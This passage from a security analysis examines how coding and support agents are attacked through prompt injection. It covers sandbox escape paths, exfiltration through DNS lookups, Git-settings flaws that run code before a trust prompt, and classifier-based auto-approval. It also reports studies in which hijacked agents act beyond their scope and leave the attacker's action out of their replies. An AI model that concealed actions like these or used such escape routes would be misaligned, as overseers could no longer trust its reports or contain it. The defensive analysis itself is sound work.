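Cursor's default allowlist includes github.com and whole groups of addresses at Google, Cloudflare and Vercel, some of which store files for any paying customer. Cursor advises companies in its network guide for cloud agents not to allow all of Amazon's storage addresses in a region, because a hijacked agent could then send data to any customer's storage there. The same objection applies to the storage addresses on Cursor's default allowlist.

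A company can permit an exact host instead of a whole family of hosts, or use a private copy of the packages it needs. GitHub's firewall also accepts a full web address, so an administrator can permit one folder on a site. OpenAI says its own Codex setup permits expected destinations, blocks some others and asks for approval when a domain is unfamiliar.

Even with a narrow list, a command can sometimes name a permitted site while reaching another one behind the same hosting service. This works because the proxy can normally read only the site name that the command gives it, and the rest of the traffic is encrypted. A company can close this gap with a proxy that decrypts and inspects the traffic.

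### Name lookups

A command that can look up site names can leak data even when its connections are blocked, because the name itself can carry the data, as in the SalesBleed attack on Salesforce. Claude Code's sandbox prevents this by not letting commands send their own lookups. Instead, the proxy checks each name against the allow-list before looking it up. This setup would also have stopped the lookup that fetched the attacker's command in the 0DIN demonstration.

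The owner of a domain can also change its address after the proxy checks it but before the connection is made, so that a domain that looked public leads to a machine inside the company. Codex checks for private addresses, but OpenAI says this reduces the risk without eliminating it. OpenAI advises companies worried about hostile domains to add controls at a lower level of the network.

### Credentials left inside

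Developers often keep access tokens in environment variables, which are settings that a terminal passes to every program it starts. Apache Magpie's *Secure agent setup* points out that even if the agent never reads these tokens, the commands it runs inherit them. Claude Code has no built-in list of credentials to hide, so the developer has to name each one.

Running an agent in a container doesn't automatically protect the data inside it. OpenAI warns that if a developer turns off Codex's own sandbox inside a container, a malicious project can steal anything in the container, including Codex's login credentials.

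The NCSC suggests a better approach, in which a proxy outside the sandbox adds the real token. With Claude Code's masking feature, a command receives only a placeholder, and the proxy replaces it with the real token in requests to sites the developer has chosen. Docker describes a similar arrangement for running Cursor, in which the host machine manages the login.

### The Git settings flaws

An agent's own software also starts programs, and these may run outside the sandbox that holds the model's commands. On 1 September 2026, Manifold Security disclosed eight flaws of this kind in seven command-line agents, including Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Grok Build. Grok Build was then a separate terminal tool from SpaceX. According to AlternativeTo's *SpaceX rebrands Cursor as Grok Build* (2026), it and Cursor's editor now share one name.

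Every Git repository has a local settings file. One setting, intended to make Git faster, names a program for Git to run when it checks which files have changed. Coding agents trigger this check when they start, so if an attacker has written the settings file, Git runs the attacker's program with all the developer's access. Heaton (2026), in *The repo someone sent you can run code before you read it*, quotes Manifold's explanation that the flaw is "in the ordinary plumbing underneath" and not in the model.

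Refusing to trust the folder would have come too late to stop the program from running. Claude Code and an agent called Hermes ran it before the developer had answered the trust prompt, Qwen Code ran it before the developer had signed in, and Grok Build ran it at the first keystroke.

The attack works only if the victim receives the whole project folder, for example as an archive or on a shared drive. Developers normally clone a repository instead, and cloning doesn't copy the local settings file. The attack is therefore much less of a threat to someone who clones public projects than to someone who opens a folder sent by a supposed client or job applicant.

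*GitSpawn* (Hyrax, 2026) reports that four of the eight flaws had no fix when Manifold published. *Opening the Folder Was the Exploit* (paddo, 2026) notes that Microsoft had fixed this kind of flaw in VS Code in 2021. Sonar found the same kind of flaw in Claude Code in April 2026, and Anthropic fixed it, but it returned in June. Five of Manifold's eight reports duplicated ones that vendors already had from people who had found the flaws independently.

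An agent can prevent the attack by overriding the dangerous setting every time it runs Git. In tests by the security vendor grith, this override blocked the attacker's program, but a safeguard Git's developers introduced in 2022 did not. Each new Git call needs the same override, which may explain how a flaw Anthropic had fixed could return.

Manifold had found a related flaw in Cursor's command-line agent that was easier to exploit, because it only required an ordinary clone of the repository. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Cursor Security Bug Allowed Repositories to Execute Commands Before Trust Verification*, the repository's command ran outside the sandbox even if the developer had turned the sandbox on. Within three days of Manifold's report in July, Cursor stopped the command from running before the developer was asked whether to trust the repository. Cursor then classed the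 report as having no security impact and published no advisory.

### OpenAI's advisories for Codex

OpenAI published three advisories for Codex on the day of Manifold's disclosure. OpenAI confirms, in the text reproduced in OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-19592* (2026), that a program named in a repository's Git settings could run outside the sandbox without the user's approval. It fixed this in version 0.131.0 of the Codex command-line program.

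OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-19593* (2026) covers a flaw in the desktop application that let other Git settings start a program as soon as the user opened a folder. Zero Day Initiative's *(Pwn2Own) OpenAI Codex External Control of System or Configuration Setting* (2026) traces the report to Pwn2Own, a hacking contest. The flaw's severity score of 9.8 out of 10 probably overstates the danger. It is calculated as if the victim doesn't have to do anything, but OpenAI and the contest's organisers both say that the user has to open the malicious folder.

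Heaton treats all three advisories as examples of the same problem, but the one recorded in MITRE's *CVE-2026-19591* (2026) differs because the attack required the model to follow instructions in a repository and run a command in PowerShell, a Microsoft command language. Codex wrongly classified the command as safe and ran it without asking for approval. The command could then change Codex's settings so that Codex would later start an attacker's MCP server. On macOS and Linux, the sandbox's default file limits could block that change, even though the approval step had missed the attack. The sandbox could not stop attacks through the two Git settings flaws, because the programs involved ran outside it.

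### Files that run later, outside the sandbox

A hijacked command can also escape indirectly, by writing a file that a program outside the sandbox later runs. *The Agent Stayed in the Sandbox. The Command Still Ran* (Miner, 2026) describes July 2026 research in which Pillar Security demonstrated such attacks. The sandbox allowed the write because the file was in the project folder.

Vendors now protect some files inside the project as well. Codex makes the folder with Git's settings and history read-only. Cursor protects Git's settings and some editor settings, and Claude Code protects those and terminal start-up files. This inconveniences developers a little, because some Git merges fail when they need to replace a protected file. Vendors protect only the files they have thought of, so an unusual development tool that runs a project file automatically could still provide a way out of the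 sandbox.

The prompt asking whether to trust a folder gives less protection than it may seem to. Datadog Security Labs found that once a developer had trusted a project, but before they had typed a request, Codex could start a program named in the project's MCP settings, and Claude Code's automatic Git checks could run a program from the repository. For an unfamiliar project, it is safer to run the whole agent in a container or virtual machine that holds no valuable credentials.

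### The equivalent for a customer-service agent

The kitchenware shop's support agent runs no shell commands, so limits on local files would add little protection. The shop can still control where its software sends data. OpenAI's *Sandbox security* advises companies that build agents to allow outbound traffic only to approved destinations. For the shop, these would be its order system, its payment system and a few other services.

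That would not cover images in the agent's replies, because the reader's browser requests them. ForcedLeak and EchoLeak both used this route. The simplest fix is to show every reply as plain text. If the shop wants pictures, its software can load only images from its own site. Permitting known-safe content works better than searching for dangerous links, since Copilot's filter missed links in a less common format. The shop also has to keep its list of allowed sites up to date, because in ForcedLeak the data got out through an expired domain.

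Links usually need a click, but they can carry data in the same way. Customers need some links, such as one for printing a return label. The model could choose "return label" from a short menu, and ordinary software could insert the correct web address for that order. The model would then not need to write web addresses, and the software would remove any that appeared in its text.

The shop can limit email similarly by having the model write the message and the software take the recipient from the customer's account. In PipeLeak, the agent emailed Salesforce records to an outsider, which this rule would have prevented. The rule would also delay customers who write from a new address, since an employee would have to check who they are.

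A fixed recipient doesn't help when the attacker is the customer in the conversation, so the shop still has to limit which orders the lookup tool can open.

### What a sandbox cannot stop

A coding agent has to be able to change the project, so a hijacked agent can add harmful code to it. Suppose a planted passage in the date library's manual persuades the agent to add a line, described as error reporting, that sends a copy of each invoice to an outside address. The sandbox would block the connection during testing, but the tests might still pass. If the developer merged the change, the line would run on the company's servers, which may have full internet access. OpenAI advises developers to review Codex's changes as they would any other pull request, because limits on the agent's commands don't apply to the finished program.

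Sandboxes also don't prevent the misuse of tools the agent is meant to have. GitHub's firewall covers programs that its cloud agent starts from the command line but not MCP servers, so a server that can post messages can still post private data. Extending the firewall to that server wouldn't help if the server needed access to the site where it posts. In GitLost, the private file got out through a GitHub comment, which the workflow was meant to write. Similarly, the shop could run its support agent in a virtual machine and still pay a false refund, because the agent would send an ordinary request to a payment system it needs to reach.

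## Can people notice a hijack and undo it?

Refund caps and sandboxes limit what a hijacked agent can do, but someone has to notice the hijack before anyone can repair the damage. People often miss it. In a test run for Anthropic, paid testers stopped about one dangerous command in seven. Agents also often leave the attacker's action out of their final reply. Automatic checks stop more than people do, but there is little evidence of how well they catch planted instructions in real use. Once someone notices, recovery depends on what the company recorded before the attack.

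### Approval prompts

An approval prompt pauses the agent until the user allows or refuses a tool call. Suppose the invoice bug report contains a planted instruction to run a setup script. The prompt shows the developer a short command with the script's name, but not the sentence in the bug report that led to the command or what the script will do.

Weak user review contributed to 105 of the 290 reports examined in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026). In 80 of those 105, users had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompt gave users too little information to decide.

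Users of Claude Code approved 93 per cent of permission prompts according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and 97 per cent according to its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most commands are harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness. The second article reports better evidence from an experiment in which a research company gave 1,053 paid testers a coding job and replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6 per cent) refused it. Testers caught about 17 per cent of these commands early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts.

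The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a developer would. But real developers also report approving actions without much thought. Wu, Wermke and colleagues surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents in *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026). Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61 per cent still often approved some kinds of action without a close look. Developers who knew of security incidents or risky practices did this more often than those who did not, so warnings alone may not help. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) cautions that repeated approval may reflect tiredness or pressure to deliver rather than growing trust in the agent.

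One remedy is to show developers fewer permission prompts. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* reports that sandboxing cut the number of prompts by 84 per cent in internal use. The remaining prompts would mostly be for actions that reach outside the sandbox. Developers should find it easier to take each one seriously, but the testers missed most dangerous commands even early in a session.

### Auto mode in Claude Code

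In Claude Code's auto mode, a second language model, the classifier, decides whether to allow many of the actions that would otherwise need a person's approval. Anthropic made this mode the default for new sessions on several plans in August 2026. If the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to proceed. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the software asks the user.

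The classifier works in two stages. A fast filter answers yes or no and leans towards blocking, then a slower check reconsiders whatever the filter stopped. Anthropic published these error rates for the two stages together:

| Test | Harmless actions blocked | Dangerous actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic staff | 0.4% | – |
| 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted | – | 17% |
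| 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out | – | 5.7% |

The fast filter alone blocked 8.5 per cent of the harmless calls and missed 1.8 per cent of the attempts to send data out. The slower check therefore makes auto mode much less annoying, but it also lets more dangerous actions through. The 17 per cent figure is a rough estimate based on only about nine misses, and the true rate could plausibly be from 9 to 30 per cent.

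Anthropic uses a probe to scan each tool result and add a warning if it finds a likely injection. It also uses a classifier to check the agent's actions. The classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but not the tool results or the agent's explanations, so planted text can't reach it directly. If a file contains an instruction to send passwords to a website, the classifier can block the request without seeing the file, because the user never asked the agent to send them.

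An attack has to get past both checks, which is harder than getting past either one. If the probe missed 10 per cent of attacks and the classifier missed 5.7 per cent, both would miss 0.57 per cent, provided their failures were unrelated. But their failures may be related, because an instruction that looks like an ordinary part of the user's task could get past the probe and also produce a tool call that looks authorised. File edits inside the project skip the classifier, on the grounds that people can review them later.

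In the experiment with paid testers, auto mode blocked 89 per cent of the dangerous commands. Trajectory Labs, an outside company commissioned by Anthropic, also tested it on planted instructions, with ten attempts in each of 72 scenarios. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. This is weak evidence of auto mode's effect, because on average only 0.09 per cent of attempts succeeded without it. The results for GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex are more informative. Attacks succeeded 19.03 per cent of the time when the agent had full access and 5.83 per cent when Codex reviewed its actions automatically. Rehberger has also reported an attack on auto mode, which is another reason to interpret the zero success rate cautiously.

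### Actions that the user never ruled out

An automatic checker has to work out from the user's request what the agent may do. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, tested this with 128 tasks such as cancelling jobs and deleting old files. In one, the user asks for old files to be deleted without saying whose, and the agent proposes deleting a colleague's files too:

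| Agent | Forbidden actions approved | Permitted actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 54% | 37% |
| Codex | 93% | 10% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 31% |

Claude Code's checker blocked 46 per cent of the forbidden actions and 37 per cent of the permitted ones, so it barely distinguished between them. But the test was hard, because 132 of the 143 forbidden actions broke a rule that appeared in neither the request nor the tool results. A person with the same information might have approved them too.

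When the researchers added the missing rule to the request, the checkers approved only 8 to 26 per cent of the same actions. The agents also proposed no forbidden actions when they repeated the tasks with the rules stated. None of these requests involved an attacker. For the separate tasks that contained planted instructions, Yang and colleagues report only how often the checkers blocked legitimate actions. Still, a developer can easily state such rules in a request, for example by asking the agent to fix the invoice date, change only the invoice folder and install nothing.

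Stating the task clearly doesn't help if the attacker writes the request. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes an exercise in which a researcher tricked an employee into pasting a malicious prompt into Claude Code. The prompt looked like ordinary instructions but also asked the agent to send out the employee's cloud credentials, and the agent did so in 24 of 25 attempts. The classifier had nothing unusual to detect because the instruction came from the user.

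### Attacks that the agent doesn't mention

A user who misses the harmful action might still learn of it from the agent's reply. In *Will the User Ever Know?*, Lee, Kim and Lee (2026) measured how often the agent carries out a planted instruction without mentioning it, using 949 pairs of user and attacker tasks from AgentDojo. GPT-4o judged whether the final reply revealed the attacker's task or its effects, and the researchers checked a sample of its judgements against human ones.

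In one banking example, a user asks about their spending and the agent answers correctly, having also carried out an action that the attacker wanted. The researchers' own attack presents the planted instruction as a follow-up from the user, then directs the agent back to the original request. Without defences, it had these results:

| Model | Agent did the attacker's task | Agent did it and said nothing |
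|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 47.8% | 38.5% |
| Qwen3-235B | 55.4% | 36.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 32.5% | 23.8% |
| GPT-4o mini | 38.5% | 17.9% |

An agent can leave a hijack out of its final reply without intending to deceive, because the reply tends to describe whatever the agent did last. Among 2,087 successful attacks of older kinds, the agent had gone back to the user's task before replying in 68 per cent of the silent cases. In 71 per cent of the cases where it mentioned the attacker's task, it had stopped straight after that task. The silent rates in the table include cases where the agent didn't complete the user's task correctly, so they don't show how often everything looked normal to the user.

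Defences reduced the number of successful attacks but didn't make the remaining ones easier to notice. With Task Shield, which checks whether each tool call serves the user's task, 11.2 per cent of attacks on Qwen3 succeeded, and nearly all of those were silent (10.8 per cent of all attacks).

All four models are old, and newer ones may disclose more. In the public competition, Claude Opus 4.5 usually failed to conceal the harmful actions it took. The study also covers only a single reply, but a developer may see the tool calls on screen and a customer may notice something later. Even so, companies shouldn't rely on the agent's account. The shop could have its payment system, not the agent, send staff a daily list of refunds.

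### What an investigator needs

A log that records only tool calls is of limited use. After a hijack, as Anthropic points out, it "just shows a successful, authorized API call". The company also needs to know what the agent read before the call:

| Record | What it helps an investigator find |
|---|---|
| The exact text of each passage, with its source, version and time of retrieval | The planted text and who could have written it |
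| Every tool call in order, with its inputs and result | What the agent did after reading the text |
| The account and token used, and the person the agent was working for | What else the attacker could reach, and which token to revoke |
| Each approval, and who or what gave it | Why nobody stopped the action |
| Every note or article the agent saved or changed | Where the text might return |

The log has to keep the text the agent read, not only a link, because an attacker can change a web page afterward. Even a complete log can't prove which sentence caused a tool call, because the model processes all the text together. An investigator can test a suspicion by rerunning the session without the suspect passage on a copy of the system. The test needs several runs because the model's choices vary.

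Such a log contains customers' private data and working attacks, so neither the support agent nor most staff should be able to read it. After the exercise with the pasted prompt, Anthropic's staff shared the prompt on their internal Slack, and someone pointed out that some of the company's agents read Slack. The staff then added a distinctive marker to the discussion so they would notice if an agent picked it up.

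Strong isolation can also hide an agent from a company's security software. Anthropic runs the code of Claude Cowork, its agent for office work, in a virtual machine that this software can't monitor. Administrators can export event logs afterwards, but Anthropic acknowledges that this is not the same as live monitoring.

### Recovery at the shop

If the shop's accounts show three refunds on orders too old to qualify, staff should first turn off the refund tool and revoke the agent's token. Revoking the token is easier if the agent has its own, as Claude Cowork does for each session, because employees can then keep working under their own accounts.

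Staff then save the logs and check what the agent read before each refund. All three sessions retrieved the same old ticket, which says the shop refunds breakages at any time. Staff keep a copy of the ticket as evidence, then delete it from the ticket system and the search index, which may hold its own copy.

Next, they look for the same claim in help articles and in the agent's saved notes. Searching for the exact sentence can miss copies that an employee or the agent reworded. The log of saved notes and articles shows which ones came from sessions that had read the ticket. If that log is missing, the shop could restore the agent's memory to a date before the ticket arrived, but it would lose any useful notes saved since.

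The log also shows which other customers' sessions retrieved the ticket or an article based on it. Staff can check the replies in those sessions and correct any false promises. Before turning refunds back on, they should ask the three original questions again on a test copy and make the payment system enforce the return limit. The shop may recover the money, but it can't recall customer records that an attacker already has.

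### Recovery in the invoice project

If the coding agent ran a planted command, the developer should disconnect the machine and use another one to revoke every token the command could have read. Someone then has to test that the old tokens no longer work, because it is easy to miss one, as Cline did.

The developer removes the planted text from the bug report, then checks the agent's memory and the project's instruction files. Anthropic warns that text planted in either is loaded again every time the agent starts. The command may also have changed Git settings or start-up files. If the command ran outside a sandbox, rebuilding the machine is safer than trying to find each change.

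The team then reviews all code merged since the agent first read the bug report, including changes that other people built on top of it. They should check added packages, altered tests and automated workflows especially carefully. If the project published a release in that period, the team should withdraw it, build a new one from reviewed code and tell users. Git can restore the earlier code but can't undo a command that has already run on a user's machine.

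Developers seem to value the ability to undo mistakes. When Wu and colleagues asked developers what would persuade them to give agents more freedom, more than half of the responses called for agents with limits, visible actions or reversible effects. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests that approval prompts should show whether an action can be undone, which would help users decide where to focus.

### Checks before deployment

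Some of these flaws are visible in an agent's code before anyone uses the agent. According to GitHub's July 2026 announcement, CodeQL 2.26.0, which analyses code without running it, adds a check for system prompt injection in JavaScript and TypeScript programs. This kind of check suits mistakes like the one behind ShareLeak, where the software put a stranger's comment among the agent's instructions.

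GitHub's newer scan for AI applications checks for risks such as indirect prompt injection in agents, according to GitHub's *AI Scan for pull requests*. A company has to turn it on separately from the general scan that the page describes. The general scan is only advisory, so it can't block a change, and it skips pull requests from forks, the copies of a project that outside contributors usually work in.

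A code scan is more useful for finding connections that nobody intended than for confirming the ones a shop built on purpose. If the shop's agent handles refunds, the shop already knows that customers' tickets reach a model that can issue them. The scan can't predict what a future ticket will contain or whether the model will obey it. Results from the tool that traced strangers' text through GitHub workflows are good evidence that scanning finds real flaws, but not that it stops attacks.

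The evidence from real use of auto mode is similarly indirect. Anthropic describes three harmful actions that auto mode blocked inside the company, including an attempt to publish an internal report, but attributes none of them to planted text. Among customer sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3 per cent of those with manual approval contained serious harm the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode. The classifier may not explain the whole difference, because users who choose auto mode may do different work. The figures also don't separate attacks from the agent's own mistakes.
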